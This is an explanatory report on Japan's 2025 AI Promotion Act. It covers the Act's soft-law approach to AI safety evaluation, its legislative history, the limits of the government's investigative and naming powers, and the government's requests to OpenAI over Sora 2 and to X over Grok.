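# Japan's AI Promotion Act and its soft-law approach to AI safety evaluation

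## What did Japan enact in 2025, and why did it choose soft law?

The AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) is the first Japanese law written specifically for artificial intelligence. Its full title describes a law to promote the research, development and use of AI-related technology. *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, by the law firm White & Case, classes it as a "fundamental law", which in Japan means a statute that sets basic policies and broad rules and leaves the detail to later measures. The Act creates a headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to draw up a national AI plan and a set of guidelines. The government may also investigate harm and advise companies. Companies have a duty to cooperate but face no penalty if they don't, and the Act doesn't require anyone to test an AI system. Its supplementary provisions call for a later review, and for further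 measures if the review shows they are needed.

### Terms

Soft law means guidelines, principles and official advice that people can ignore without legal punishment. An example is the AI Guidelines for Business, which Japan's communications and economy ministries issued in April 2024 for developers, providers and users of AI. Hard law means duties set by statute and backed by orders or penalties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

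A safety evaluation checks an AI system against stated safety criteria, through tests, document review or other means. For example, a hospital might put several hundred prepared questions to a medical chatbot and count the harmful answers. Red teaming tests a system's safeguards from an attacker's point of view. Meta said at a government hearing in September 2024 that experts from inside and outside the company run repeated red-teaming exercises on its models before release (Japan's Cabinet Office, *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨*, 2024). A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could enable severe harm, such as guiding an untrained person through making a nerve agent.

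### From the Hiroshima summit to the Act

Japan's main early moves on AI rules were diplomatic. It held the G7 presidency in 2023, and after the Hiroshima summit that May it started the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI. By December the G7 leaders had endorsed voluntary guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. Britain held a summit on AI safety in November 2023, and Japan followed Britain and the United States in founding an institute for technical work on AI safety. The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that also investigates software security.

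Policymakers in Tokyo were considering statutory rules for the most capable models at the time. In the same month, 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues (2024), members of a working group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, circulated a draft on legal governance, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*. They asked whether Japan needed to regulate "frontier" models by law, as they saw Europe, the United States and China starting to do. The party's white paper that April, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), took voluntary action as the base and added soft law and the minimum necessary hard law.

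On 22 May 2024 the AI Strategy Council, the government's panel of outside experts, decided to start work on legal regulation that summer. According to Jiji Press's *AI法規制、検討開始へ 戦略会議で決定* (2024), the regulation would mainly target developers of generative AI with a high potential for harm, to prevent models that lead to human-rights abuses, weapons production, crime or terrorism. The Cabinet Office's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), published the same month, outlined how such a law might work. A statute would set basic duties on risk management and disclosure, and specialist bodies such as Japan AISI would write the details with industry, an arrangement the paper called "co-regulation". It also listed the objections: compliance costs, a chilling effect on business, and the difficulty of enforcing rules online against developers who refuse to comply.

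In July the council set up the AI Institutional Study Group to decide whether Japan needed a law. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the group, whose fourteen members included legal scholars, practising lawyers, people from industry associations, one consumer representative and the head of Japan AISI. They took evidence from about fifteen researchers, companies and other bodies, and approved a draft report on 26 December. The same day, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told ministers to prepare a bill.

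A public consultation then drew 4,557 comments. According to the minutes of the final meeting, the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), about 2,000 individuals sent most of them, and roughly three quarters of these individuals' comments concerned matters such as false information and regulation. Thirty-eight organisations also replied, and many asked the government to avoid excessive investigations or certification. The group adopted its report on 4 February 2025 without substantive changes. Parliament passed the Act on 28 May. Part of it took effect when the government promulgated it on 4 June, and it took full effect on 1 September.

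The process began with the idea of imposing special legal duties on developers of the riskiest models. That idea was dropped sometime between May 2024 and February 2025, and the report recommended no such duties.

### The government's reasons

Officials justify the Act on the grounds that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many of its people are anxious about the technology. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a briefing for its expert panel, reported that 9.1% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI in 2023, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. A year later, the figure was 26.7% in Japan and 68.8% in the United States. Private investment in AI in Japan was about $0.9 billion in 2024, the fourteenth-highest in the world, compared with about $109 billion in the United States. The officials concluded that failing to use AI at all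 was the greatest risk.

On public anxiety, the study group relied on a survey of 17 countries. Its report, Japan's Cabinet Office's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), notes that only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, and that 77% thought AI needed regulation. Taken alone, those numbers would seem to favour hard law. The group set against them the claim that Japan already had a good deal of it. It listed fourteen kinds of risk and the main statutes that apply to each, among them these:

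| Risk | Existing law the study group listed |
|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to write a computer virus | Penal Code; law against unauthorised computer access |
| Deepfake pornography or voice fraud | Penal Code; Civil Code; child pornography law |
| An AI-equipped product, such as a self-driving car, malfunctions | Road vehicle, medical device and product liability laws |
| Biased decisions on hiring or dismissal | Labour, data protection and disability discrimination laws |
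| Humans lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) | None |

The list is persuasive for fraud and defamation, and prosecutors had already used the Penal Code in AI cases, but it is weaker for dangerous capabilities. Cars and medical devices need approval in advance, whereas criminal law mostly applies after someone has done harm. It can punish a user who makes a computer virus with a model, but it does not require the developer to check beforehand whether the model can write one. The fourteen risks do not include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study group discussed these separately, along with cyberattacks, and left both to the responsible ministries for further study.

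The group argued for soft law by comparing statutes that carry penalties with guidelines. Penalties let the authorities compel companies, but a statute that carries them must state exactly what it forbids, which takes time, and it may hold back the field. Guidelines can keep up with the technology but depend on companies' willingness to follow them. The group also argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new regulation might make them more cautious about research and services than they need to be. It therefore recommended that the state respect companies' own initiative and regulate by law only where it could not expect voluntary effort to work. It also held that a statute without penalties can have some effect, because companies respond to duties once they are written into law.

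That reasoning depends heavily on corporate culture. It is plausible for Japanese companies but less obviously so for foreign ones, which the group noted supply much of the generative AI that people in Japan use. To address this, the group recommended that the law explicitly cover foreign companies on the same terms as domestic ones.

### The argument over the most capable models

The official minutes rarely name the members who spoke, but they show disagreement. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) records the opening meeting on 2 August 2024. One member proposed that developers of AI models report regularly on their risk management and report any serious incident, while the state monitored them continuously. Under this proposal, providers and users would stay under existing laws and guidelines. Another member named highly capable general-purpose systems and systems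 built for malicious ends as candidates for hard law. A member who had explained the AI Guidelines for Business to foreign companies said that their attention moved to other subjects when they heard the guidelines carried no penalty. The same member thought that major companies complied with soft law anyway and wanted restraint in regulation for the time being, but saw a case for using legal force to obtain information.

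Of the companies that gave evidence, Microsoft went furthest in proposing binding rules. At the hearing held by Japan's Cabinet Office on 12 September, it said developers of very high-risk models should have to notify the government, with the threshold set by computing power. The state would license operators of computing infrastructure, who could see when a customer crossed the threshold and check that the customer had notified the government. Google preferred to improve existing law and fill only the gaps. NTT, the telecommunications group, wanted to start with soft law and later introduce hard law based on documented cases of harm.

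NTT's sequence makes sense for fraud or copyright, where cases are frequent and each does limited damage. It works badly for a dangerous capability, because the first documented case could be the disaster a rule should prevent.

The most detailed case against binding rules came from two Japanese AI companies, ABEJA and Preferred Networks, two days earlier. The minutes, Japan's Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), set out several distinct objections:

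- ABEJA argued that risk depends on the use of a system, so that the law should regulate uses and leave the underlying technology alone.
- ABEJA also saw little point in making developers disclose their red teaming. Without common methods and datasets, nobody could compare the results, and the know-how lay with large American companies.
- Preferred Networks rejected thresholds based on a model's size, because the quality of training data increasingly mattered more.
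- It doubted that foreign companies would ever hand security-related information to Japan, even if a statute told them to.
- It expected the market to weed out unethical AI, since developers and their customers both fear for their reputations, and it warned that a country that fell behind could not catch up.

The point about red teaming was strong in 2024, but it supports developing common methods as much as it supports not requiring testing. The point about foreign companies is weaker than it seems, because a company that would defy a Japanese statute has even less reason to follow a Japanese guideline. On reputation, a member replied that it mattered but that important areas sometimes needed hard law and active enforcement of existing law.

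Competition with the United States was also a concern. One member warned in August that if Japan regulated more strictly than America, developers would lose their reason to work in Japan. Microsoft had modelled its notification duty on a 2023 American executive order, which the White House revoked on 20 January 2025, two weeks before the study group adopted its report. The group also came to share some of the doubts about thresholds, noting that developers were now building highly capable models that did not depend on scale. It left open what criteria a rule should use.

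By December 2024 most members supported a law without penalties, at least to begin with. One of them explained in Japan's Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) that penalties in a first step would focus attention on the details of the duties, whereas a flexible law could lead to a next stage once the government had experience of running it. But another member at the same meeting warned that within three years new risks might lie beyond the law's reach, and at the final meeting in February another said that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights could outweigh short-term innovation. Matsuo, the chair, thought the result had avoided a simple choice between hard and soft law, as he said in Japan's Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), because the government would gain some power to investigate while the rest stayed flexible. That describes the design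 fairly, but the group postponed the question of whether a power to investigate would achieve much without a penalty behind it.

### Who does what

Responsibility for the system is spread over several bodies:

- The AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and to which every cabinet minister belongs, directs AI policy across government and can ask other bodies to cooperate.
- The Cabinet Office prepares the strategy and coordinates the ministries.
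- The expert panel, which Matsuo also chairs, advises on the national plan and the guidelines under the Act; its sixteen members include the head of Japan AISI and the chief executive of ABEJA.
- The communications and economy ministries write and update the AI Guidelines for Business.
- Japan AISI develops methods and practical guides for safety evaluation and works with its counterparts abroad.

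The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found in a June 2025 paper that only the communications and economy ministries had any AI expertise, and that theirs was limited. CSIS (2025) added that the Cabinet Office relies on staff whom those ministries lend it for short periods. Planned spending reflects the Act's emphasis on promotion. According to White & Case, the government's draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 allocates 455.9 billion of 502.7 billion yen to building up Japan's capacity to develop AI, and 1.1 billion to AI governance.

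## What must companies do under the Act, and what can the government do if they refuse?

The only firm duty the Act places on a company that develops, sells or uses AI in Japan is to cooperate with government measures. If the company refuses, officials can ask again, offer advice and warn the public about a risk. They can't fine the company, search its offices or order it to hand anything over. It is uncertain whether they may publish its name to pressure it, because the Act does not mention naming.

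### The duty to cooperate

One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law-firm newsletter, treats Article 7 as effectively the only one of the Act's 28 articles that imposes anything on companies. In Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), the English version on the justice ministry's translation website, Article 7 covers anyone who intends to develop or provide AI products or services, or to use AI in business in some other way. The Act calls each of them a "utilization business operator". Operators are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures.

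The Cabinet Office deliberately chose the word "must" for businesses. It modelled the bill on a 2014 law promoting medical research, under which businesses need only endeavour to cooperate. The AI bill kept that softer wording for research institutes and citizens but dropped it for businesses. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they go to the cabinet, asked why. The Cabinet Office replied on 20 January 2025 that AI can facilitate crime, data leaks and copyright infringement when people use it for improper ends or in inappropriate ways. It reasoned that businesses hope to profit from the technology that creates these dangers, so they could bear a responsibility to help keep its use proper.

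The Act requires companies to cooperate with government "measures", but it does not define cooperation, set a deadline, or specify whether a company may refuse a request that would expose trade secrets. A company could also argue that a single letter from an official is not a "measure". This argument is weak if the letter is part of the research that Article 16 assigns to the government, since the Act lists that research among its "basic measures".

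The drafting history counts against reading Articles 7 and 13 together as a duty to test. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines, and Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures. A lawyer might argue that guidelines are a government measure, so businesses must follow them, including anything in them about testing. But in notes for the Bureau in January 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office described the guidelines it had in mind as having no compulsory force. The lawyer's reading would also make every guideline legally binding without a vote in parliament.

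The Act's definition of an operator includes anyone who *intends* to develop or provide a product, so a developer falls under Article 7 before it releases a model. Research laboratories are harder to classify. Under Article 6, research institutes need only endeavour to cooperate, and Japan's Cabinet Office counted private research bodies among them in its notes of December 2024. But it also called the distinction between institutes and operators relative, and deliberately let the two groups overlap. A laboratory that sells access to its models would therefore struggle to avoid the stronger duty in Article 7 by calling itself a research institute.

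No article of the Act explicitly covers foreign developers, although the study group had recommended that the law do so. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a commentary by a partner in a law firm, reports that discussions in the Diet, Japan's parliament, clarified that the Act should apply to them. That is probably right, given how broadly Article 7 defines an operator. But the Act does not require foreign developers to open an office or appoint a representative in Japan, so officials may have no one there to answer their inquiries.

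Article 3(4) comes closest to a rule about development itself. Based on the same dangers that the Cabinet Office cited to the Bureau, it provides that "necessary measures must be implemented", including measures to ensure transparency in how people develop and use AI. This is a principle of policy, not a disclosure duty for developers, and the Japanese word for the measures, *shisaku*, ordinarily refers to what a government does. The Cabinet Office gave the Bureau three examples: watermarks on AI-generated content, controls on the learning and disclosure of personal information, and information about how a developer collects data, none of which would show what a model can do for someone planning an attack.

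The Act does not require companies to test their models, assess the risks or file reports. A developer that never checked whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent would not be breaking any of its rules.

### What the government may investigate

Under Article 16, the government is to collect information on AI trends at home and abroad, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and interests, consider countermeasures, and carry out other useful studies. It is then to use the results to give guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and others, or "take other necessary measures". Japan's Cabinet Office had in mind collecting information through, for example, questionnaires about how organisations develop and use AI. The article gives the government no power to demand documents, enter premises or question staff.

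The analysis of cases covers only harm that has already occurred. In December 2024, Japan's Cabinet Office planned for the state to investigate both when AI infringed people's rights and when it created a risk of doing so. By January, the draft article covered only actual infringements, and the Act keeps that limit. The limit matters most for dangerous capabilities. For example, the government would have no case to analyse if a model could guide an amateur through growing a pathogen but nobody had yet used it that way.

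The infringement must also stem from a wrongful purpose or an inappropriate method. Japan's Cabinet Office illustrated a wrongful purpose with a developer that trains a model on virus-writing data so that people without expertise can produce malware. A general-purpose model that picks up the same skill from ordinary training data doesn't fit this example well, because nobody intended the result. The office's example of an inappropriate method is a developer that knowingly trains on a pirate website and neglects to stop the model from producing close copies. If neglecting a safeguard can be an inappropriate method, releasing a powerful model without checking it might be one too. But officials could use that argument only after somebody's rights had been infringed.

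Article 16 allows officials to act before any harm occurs. They may follow trends, and the article's reference to other studies is broad enough to include research on biological or cyber risks. The Cabinet Office also expected them to issue alerts about cases that might infringe people's rights. But the article gives the government no way to make a developer reveal what it knows about future dangers.

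Article 25(1) lets the AI Strategic Headquarters request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies. The Cabinet Office expected these agencies to include the IPA, Japan AISI's parent body. Article 25(2) lets the headquarters ask anyone else, including companies, for cooperation if it finds this "particularly necessary". The Cabinet Office took this wording from existing laws on intellectual property and ocean policy and intended it for purposes such as hearings with outside experts. The provision is unlikely to let the headquarters force companies to hand over confidential test results, and it attaches no consequence to a refusal.

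Under the review clause in the supplementary provisions, the government is to weigh international trends and social and economic change when it reviews the Act. Japan's Cabinet Office explained that a review should follow if a risk that is not yet apparent emerges or seems likely to emerge, and that the review could extend to new legislation. This is the only provision clearly drafted with future risks in mind. It sets no deadline, and any new duty for companies would need another act of parliament.

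### Where the power to name is supposed to come from

Officials did plan to name companies. On 20 January 2025, the day the Cabinet Office answered the Bureau's question about Article 7, they told Jiji Press that the bill would let the government investigate malicious cases that existing laws could not deal with, give the business direct guidance, and then publish its name. They said the bill would contain no penalties or orders to improve.

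The Act as passed provides for guidance but does not mention publishing companies' names. The power to name them can therefore only come from the phrase "take other necessary measures" in Article 16. Japan's Cabinet Office told the Bureau that it expected these measures to include alerts to the public, new policies to promote AI, and a review of existing rules. Naming was not on the list. The list was not exhaustive, so this doesn't rule naming out, but the drafters would probably have raised such a sensitive power with the government's own legal checkers. The Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the Act mentions guidance, advice and information, but also leaves out naming.

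The government nonetheless reads the Act as allowing it to name firms that do not cooperate. Ministers' statements to the Diet about this reading are good evidence of how they intend to use the law. But those statements can't create a power that the Diet did not enact, and a court would start from the words of Article 16.

Diet committees adopted two supplementary resolutions setting out how they want the government to apply the Act. Such resolutions have political weight but no legal force. The House of Representatives' cabinet committee adopted the first on 24 April 2025. In item 9 of the text circulated by Japan's Cabinet Office, the committee asks officials to respect trade secrets and avoid excessive burdens or demands for disclosure when they investigate or advise businesses. It also asks the government to study "effective measures" for businesses that do not respond to guidance or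 advice on matters that could create serious risks, and to act on the result.

The House of Councillors' cabinet committee adopted its own resolution on 27 May, repeating the caution about trade secrets and extending the request for effective measures to foreign businesses. It also said the government should gather information quickly from businesses and users and build a system to detect actual or potential accidents early. Both committees wanted the government to consider regulation proportionate to the risk if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

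Neither resolution mentions publicly naming uncooperative firms. The committees asked the government to look for a remedy against such firms, which suggests they thought the bill didn't already provide an adequate one. They may have regarded naming as available but too weak, so the resolutions don't prove that the power is missing. But lawmakers in both houses knew before the Act passed that firms might refuse to cooperate, and they left the problem for later.

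Under Article 16, the government may advise anyone on the basis of its research, whether or not they have violated an obligation. The article does not spell out a power to name uncooperative businesses. According to the law firm Oh-Ebashi's newsletter (2025), policy discussions raised this possibility, but no formal mechanism for it exists yet. Chambers inaccurately ties guidance under Article 16 to a business violating its obligations, and its statement that the government may disclose the violator's name when it deems this necessary is an interpretation of the article.

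### The law on guidance and publication

Japanese officials often regulate by making requests, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 governs how they do it. That law defines administrative guidance as a non-binding request, recommendation or piece of advice by which an authority seeks some action from a particular person. An authority can give guidance within its field of responsibility without a specific statute authorizing it. Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act adds less power than it seems to, because a ministry responsible for the software industry could already have asked an AI developer about its tests.

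Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act sets the main limits on guidance. Officials must stay within their organisation's responsibilities, remember that guidance works only through the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and not treat anyone unfavourably for declining to follow it. Under Article 35 they must make clear what they want, why, and who is responsible for the request, and in most cases they must put this in writing if the recipient asks.

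The courts take seriously the principle that following official guidance must be voluntary. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of Musashino, which had pressed a property developer to donate money towards schools. The city was known to refuse water connections to developers who ignored its guidance, and the court held that the city's pressure went beyond a lawful request.

There is some tension between these rules, which treat cooperation as voluntary, and Article 7, which says businesses must cooperate. The government's best argument for naming companies that refuse relies on Article 7. It could argue that these companies have breached a statutory duty, so publishing their refusal does not punish them for ignoring mere advice. The weakness of this argument is that Parliament can create a legal duty without attaching a sanction, and the drafters of this Act set out to do that.

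Publicly naming a firm raises a separate problem because the same announcement can warn people about a danger, such as contaminated food, or shame the firm into compliance. Japanese courts and scholars generally accept that authorities can publish information to protect the public without a specific statute. But the prevailing scholarly view is that they need a basis in legislation to use publication as a sanction.

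The leading example of a warning that went wrong came in 1996, when the health ministry announced that it could not rule out radish sprouts from one farm as the cause of a mass outbreak of food poisoning among schoolchildren in the city of Sakai. Sales collapsed across the country, and growers sued. The Tokyo High Court held in 2003 that the ministry did not need a specific statute to inform the public. It still found the state liable, because the ministry had released an uncertain finding in a way that led people to believe the sprouts were to blame.

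Parliament has explicitly provided for public naming as a sanction elsewhere. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act allows the labour minister to demand reports from employers and to give them advice, guidance or recommendations. If an employer breaks certain rules and then ignores a recommendation, the minister may publish that fact. An employer that fails to report, or reports falsely, faces a fine. The AI Promotion Act provides for advice and guidance, but not for recommendations, compulsory reports, publication or fines. It is therefore hard to argue that "other necessary measures" includes an unstated power to name companies publicly.

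### A refusal, step by step

Suppose a foreign company offers a general-purpose model to users in Japan. The Cabinet Office wants to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it asks for the results of the developer's own tests. Nobody is known to have misused the model in this way. The developer declines, citing trade secrets and the danger of sharing the details.

1. The Cabinet Office first needs a legal footing. It can't rely on the analysis of infringements, because no infringement has occurred. It can treat the request as part of its research on trends and risks under Article 16, or send it for the headquarters under Article 25(2) if the matter is "particularly necessary". There is a small complication about who should sign the letter. Japan's Cabinet Office told the Bureau that its new administrative task was to encourage other ministries' AI measures,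 and that it would not carry out measures itself. A cautious official might therefore use the headquarters' name or bring in the economy ministry.

2. The office then sends its request, and the rules on administrative guidance would very likely apply. It must explain what it wants and why. It may ask for existing results, for a summary, or even for new tests. It can't require the developer to run any, so a company that has done no biological testing can truthfully reply that it has nothing to send.

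3. The developer refuses. The government can argue that it has breached Article 7. The developer can answer that cooperation does not mean surrendering secrets, and it can point to both committees' warnings against excessive demands for disclosure. Even if the government is right, no fine follows and no official may enter the developer's offices. Suing would not help either. The Supreme Court held in 2002, in a dispute between the city of Takarazuka and the owner of a pachinko gaming parlour, that public authorities can't go to court merely to make someone perform an administrative duty unless a statute allows it.

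4. Officials can try again on easier terms. They might offer to read the results at the developer's premises, accept a version without the hazardous details, or suggest that it deal with technical staff at Japan AISI. If the developer has already shared something with Japan AISI, the headquarters could ask the IPA for it under Article 25(1), though a confidentiality agreement might stand in the way. Officials may also advise the developer to strengthen its safeguards. They may not retaliate, for example by holding up a permit that it needs for an unrelated business.

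5. The government considers going public. It may warn people about the biological risks of AI in general, and it may name the model if it has solid evidence of a danger that users need to know about. In this case it has no such evidence, since the developer has kept the results. An announcement that the company declined to share them would be true, but it would tell users little about whether the model is safe. Its main effect would be pressure. This makes it look like a sanction, for which the Act gives no clear authority, and the developer could sue the state for damages. If the announcement implied that the model was dangerous, the government would be repeating the health ministry's mistake with the radish sprouts.

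6. If someone later uses the model in an attack, the position changes only in part. The government may now analyse the case under Article 16, as long as it can trace the harm to a wrongful purpose or an inappropriate method. The attacker's own purpose would probably be enough. The police can investigate the attacker with the compulsory powers of criminal procedure, which don't depend on the AI Promotion Act. Under the Act itself, the developer's test results remain something that officials can only ask for.

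7. The last option is to change the law. The review clause calls for this if the government finds it necessary, and the working group's outline of November 2026 includes binding duties and penalties. Until parliament passes such amendments, the developer in this example can go on refusing without any legal penalty.

The government has more leverage in practice than the steps suggest on paper. A developer that sells to Japanese ministries, banks or hospitals has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the Cabinet Office, and many would send at least a summary at the second step. The government has the least leverage over a company with few customers in Japan, or one whose results are so bad that disclosing them would hurt it more than a public dispute.

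## What happened when the government used these powers?

In the two best-documented cases, the government asked a foreign company to stop harm that was already visible. It approached OpenAI in October 2025 because people were using its Sora 2 video model to copy Japanese anime, and X in January 2026 because people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people. Ministers named both companies publicly, but they were announcing requests, and neither request, as reported, concerned dangerous capabilities. In a draft outline in November 2026, the working group acknowledged that some businesses had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16, but it did not name them.

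### OpenAI and Sora 2, October 2025

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, a month after the Act took full effect. The model turns a written prompt into a short video with sound. Many of the first clips copied Japanese material. Engadget's *Japan asks OpenAI not to infringe on 'irreplaceable' manga and anime content* mentions Dragon Ball and Pokémon among the copied franchises.

On 2 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and at the time deputy secretary-general of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, called the videos a "serious legal and political problem", according to *Japan sends warning to OpenAI over Sora 2 anime videos*. He then suggested that the government could use Article 16 of the Act if the problem continued. He wanted officials to ask OpenAI about the basic specifications of Sora 2, its filtering measures, and its record of deleting material, according to Neowin's *"Stop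 ripping off manga and anime," Japan's government warns OpenAI*.

Article 16 would have suited this case fairly well, since the clips resembled the Cabinet Office's pirate-website example of an inappropriate method. Officials could watch the copies in the app, but proof would have been difficult because only OpenAI knew what it had trained the model on and how its filters worked. Shiozaki's questions were therefore sensible.

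The Cabinet Office made its request to OpenAI on Monday 6 October. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reported that Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, disclosed it at a press conference that Friday. Kiuchi said the government had asked the company "not to engage in any actions that could constitute copyright infringement".

Two days later the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, gave more detail on television. The Japan Times (2025) reported Taira's account of the request:

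- OpenAI should change from an opt-out model to an opt-in model. Under opt-out, people can use a character until its owner objects. Under opt-in, the company needs the owner's approval first.
- It should let copyright holders request the deletion of content.

Taira also called for a mechanism to pay owners when people use their characters, though it is less clear whether the government had raised this with OpenAI.

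The request seems to have been ordinary administrative guidance. Kiuchi presented it as a matter of copyright, and Taira had urged big technology firms on 7 October to act voluntarily. Article 16 remained a possible next step for the government. The threat to use it in the Sora 2 case came from a lawmaker who did not speak for the government at the time.

It is unclear how much the request changed. According to the comics news site Comics Beat, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 3 October that rights holders would get more control over how people could use their characters. That was one day after Shiozaki's first warning but three days before the Cabinet Office made its request. OpenAI was facing a wider backlash over copyright by then, so the Japanese warning was at most one reason among several.

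As of 10 October, OpenAI planned to offer rights holders an opt-out system, be more transparent about training data, and strengthen its filters, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks technology regulation. The transparency and filters were steps towards what Japanese politicians wanted, but Taira said the government had asked OpenAI to give up the opt-out system.

Japanese rights holders were still dissatisfied on 27 October, when the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), which represents them against piracy abroad, wrote to OpenAI. In *OpenAI 社に「Sora 2」の運用に関する要望書を提出* (2025), CODA says it had confirmed that Sora 2 was producing large numbers of videos that matched or closely resembled Japanese works, and it concluded that OpenAI had trained the model on those works. It asked the company to stop training on its members' content without permission and to respond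 sincerely to their complaints. It also rejected the opt-out approach, arguing that Japanese copyright law generally requires permission in advance and has no system that lets a company avoid liability by accepting objections later.

Three weeks after the government's request, CODA, the main Japanese complainant, still had no reliable account from OpenAI of what was in the training data and had to infer it from the videos. The government could have asked for an account through a formal inquiry under Article 16, although OpenAI would have been free to decline without penalty.

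Neither Kiuchi nor Taira described OpenAI as uncooperative in these statements. The government's expert panel on AI discussed the subject again on 4 November. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Yohei Sadoshima, who runs a creative agency, told the panel that Japanese publishers, film studios and game companies had done little more than raise the issue, while American AI companies were shaping the rules through litigation. He thought leaving the matter to private firms would take too long. Kimi Onoda, who had just become minister for AI strategy, agreed that the state should look at copyright as a problem private firms could not handle alone.

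At the same meeting, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, made the broader point that the government needed a way to monitor whether businesses followed its guidelines. He wanted some form of progress report from the providers of models with a large effect on people's lives. Ministers can learn about copied cartoons from the news, but without reports like these they have no similar way to learn that a developer has skipped a safety test.

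### X and Grok, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and available on his social network, X. In early January 2026 there was a surge of posts on X in which users told Grok to alter photographs of real people, often to undress or sexualise them. Some of the pictures showed minors.

xAI had begun to restrict Grok before Japan commented publicly. On 14 January, xAI announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block covered all users, including paying subscribers, and that the company had limited image generation and editing a week earlier. The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X’s AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026) reported that xAI also blocked users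 from generating such images in jurisdictions "where it's illegal", without specifying which ones.

On 16 January, Onoda told reporters that the Cabinet Office had asked X Corp to make immediate improvements and that the company had not yet responded. She said the government would examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if the situation did not improve.

Bernama's *JAPAN CALLS ON X TO TAKE MEASURES AGAINST AI-GENERATED SEXUALISED IMAGES* (2026), which carries a story by the Japanese agency Kyodo News, reports that officials asked X how it planned to deal with the problem. They also sent X written questions about its safeguards against deepfakes and other images that violate people's privacy, according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site relaying a Bloomberg story.

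The legal basis for what headlines called a "probe" is not entirely clear. Kyodo reported that the government might issue guidance based on the AI law if it saw no improvement, which implies that it had not yet formally used Article 16. But the written questions to X about its safeguards closely resemble the questionnaires that the Cabinet Office expected to use to gather information under the article. Officials had probably begun the kind of inquiry that Article 16 provides for, but had not yet issued the guidance that it allows them to give afterwards.

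Formal guidance would not have bound X, but it might have helped officials argue that a company ignoring them was breaching Article 7. It was also the step before publicly naming a company in the plans officials described in January 2025.

In a general public statement, X said it acted to remove high-priority content that broke its rules, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual nudity. The statement did not address the Cabinet Office's questions, and as of 16 January Onoda was still waiting for a reply. According to CryptoRank, officials thought the new restrictions had not fully contained the risk.

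The restrictions were a real change, but on this evidence Japan can claim little credit for them. Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked access to Grok, and Britain and Canada had announced investigations. Losing access to a country is a more serious threat than anything in the AI Promotion Act. The Cabinet Office may have contacted X privately before xAI's announcement on 14 January, which could have added to the pressure. X also had reason to listen to Japan, where tens of millions of people reportedly use the network.

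### Did the government "name" X?

Some websites for compliance staff describe the Grok case as the first use of the Act's power to name firms. For example, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan AI Regulation 2026* cites another site, MailMate, as reporting that Japanese authorities had "announced a naming action" over sexual deepfakes, and treats this as the first real test of the law.

Onoda announced that the Cabinet Office had asked X for improvements and was considering what to do if none came. X had not yet received guidance under the Act, so it could not have ignored any. It had not answered by the day of the press conference, but Onoda's statement doesn't show that it refused. Kyodo, which covered the announcement, described the Cabinet Office's action as a request and compared it with the request to OpenAI the year before.

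The Grok case was not the first time the government named a company, whether naming is defined broadly or narrowly. If any public mention of a company in connection with harm counts, Kiuchi had already named OpenAI in October 2025. Narrowly, naming means publishing a firm's identity because it has refused to cooperate, and the January announcement did not do that. The announcement must still have put pressure on X, whatever the government called it, because a minister told the national press that the company had not replied to her officials about sexualised images.

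The government had not tested its doubtful legal authority to use naming as a sanction, or how naming would affect a company that had decided to refuse. A company that believed the government had used a recognised sanction against X might still expect the same treatment for withholding test results.

### The government's verdict on Article 16

By the spring of 2026, the government's advisers were openly discussing the weaknesses of Article 16. According to Cabinet Office minutes, Ikegai pointed out at the expert panel's meeting on 9 April that the article provides only for voluntary information gathering. He said that as AI became part of society's infrastructure, the difficulty was how to make the government's guidance, advice and information more effective.

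Atsushi Okada, a practising lawyer on the panel, put more emphasis on making full use of the existing law. He wanted the government to investigate important issues under the Act, and to use its investigative power quickly against malicious infringements of rights. He wanted this combined with better conditions for creators who are willing to license their work.

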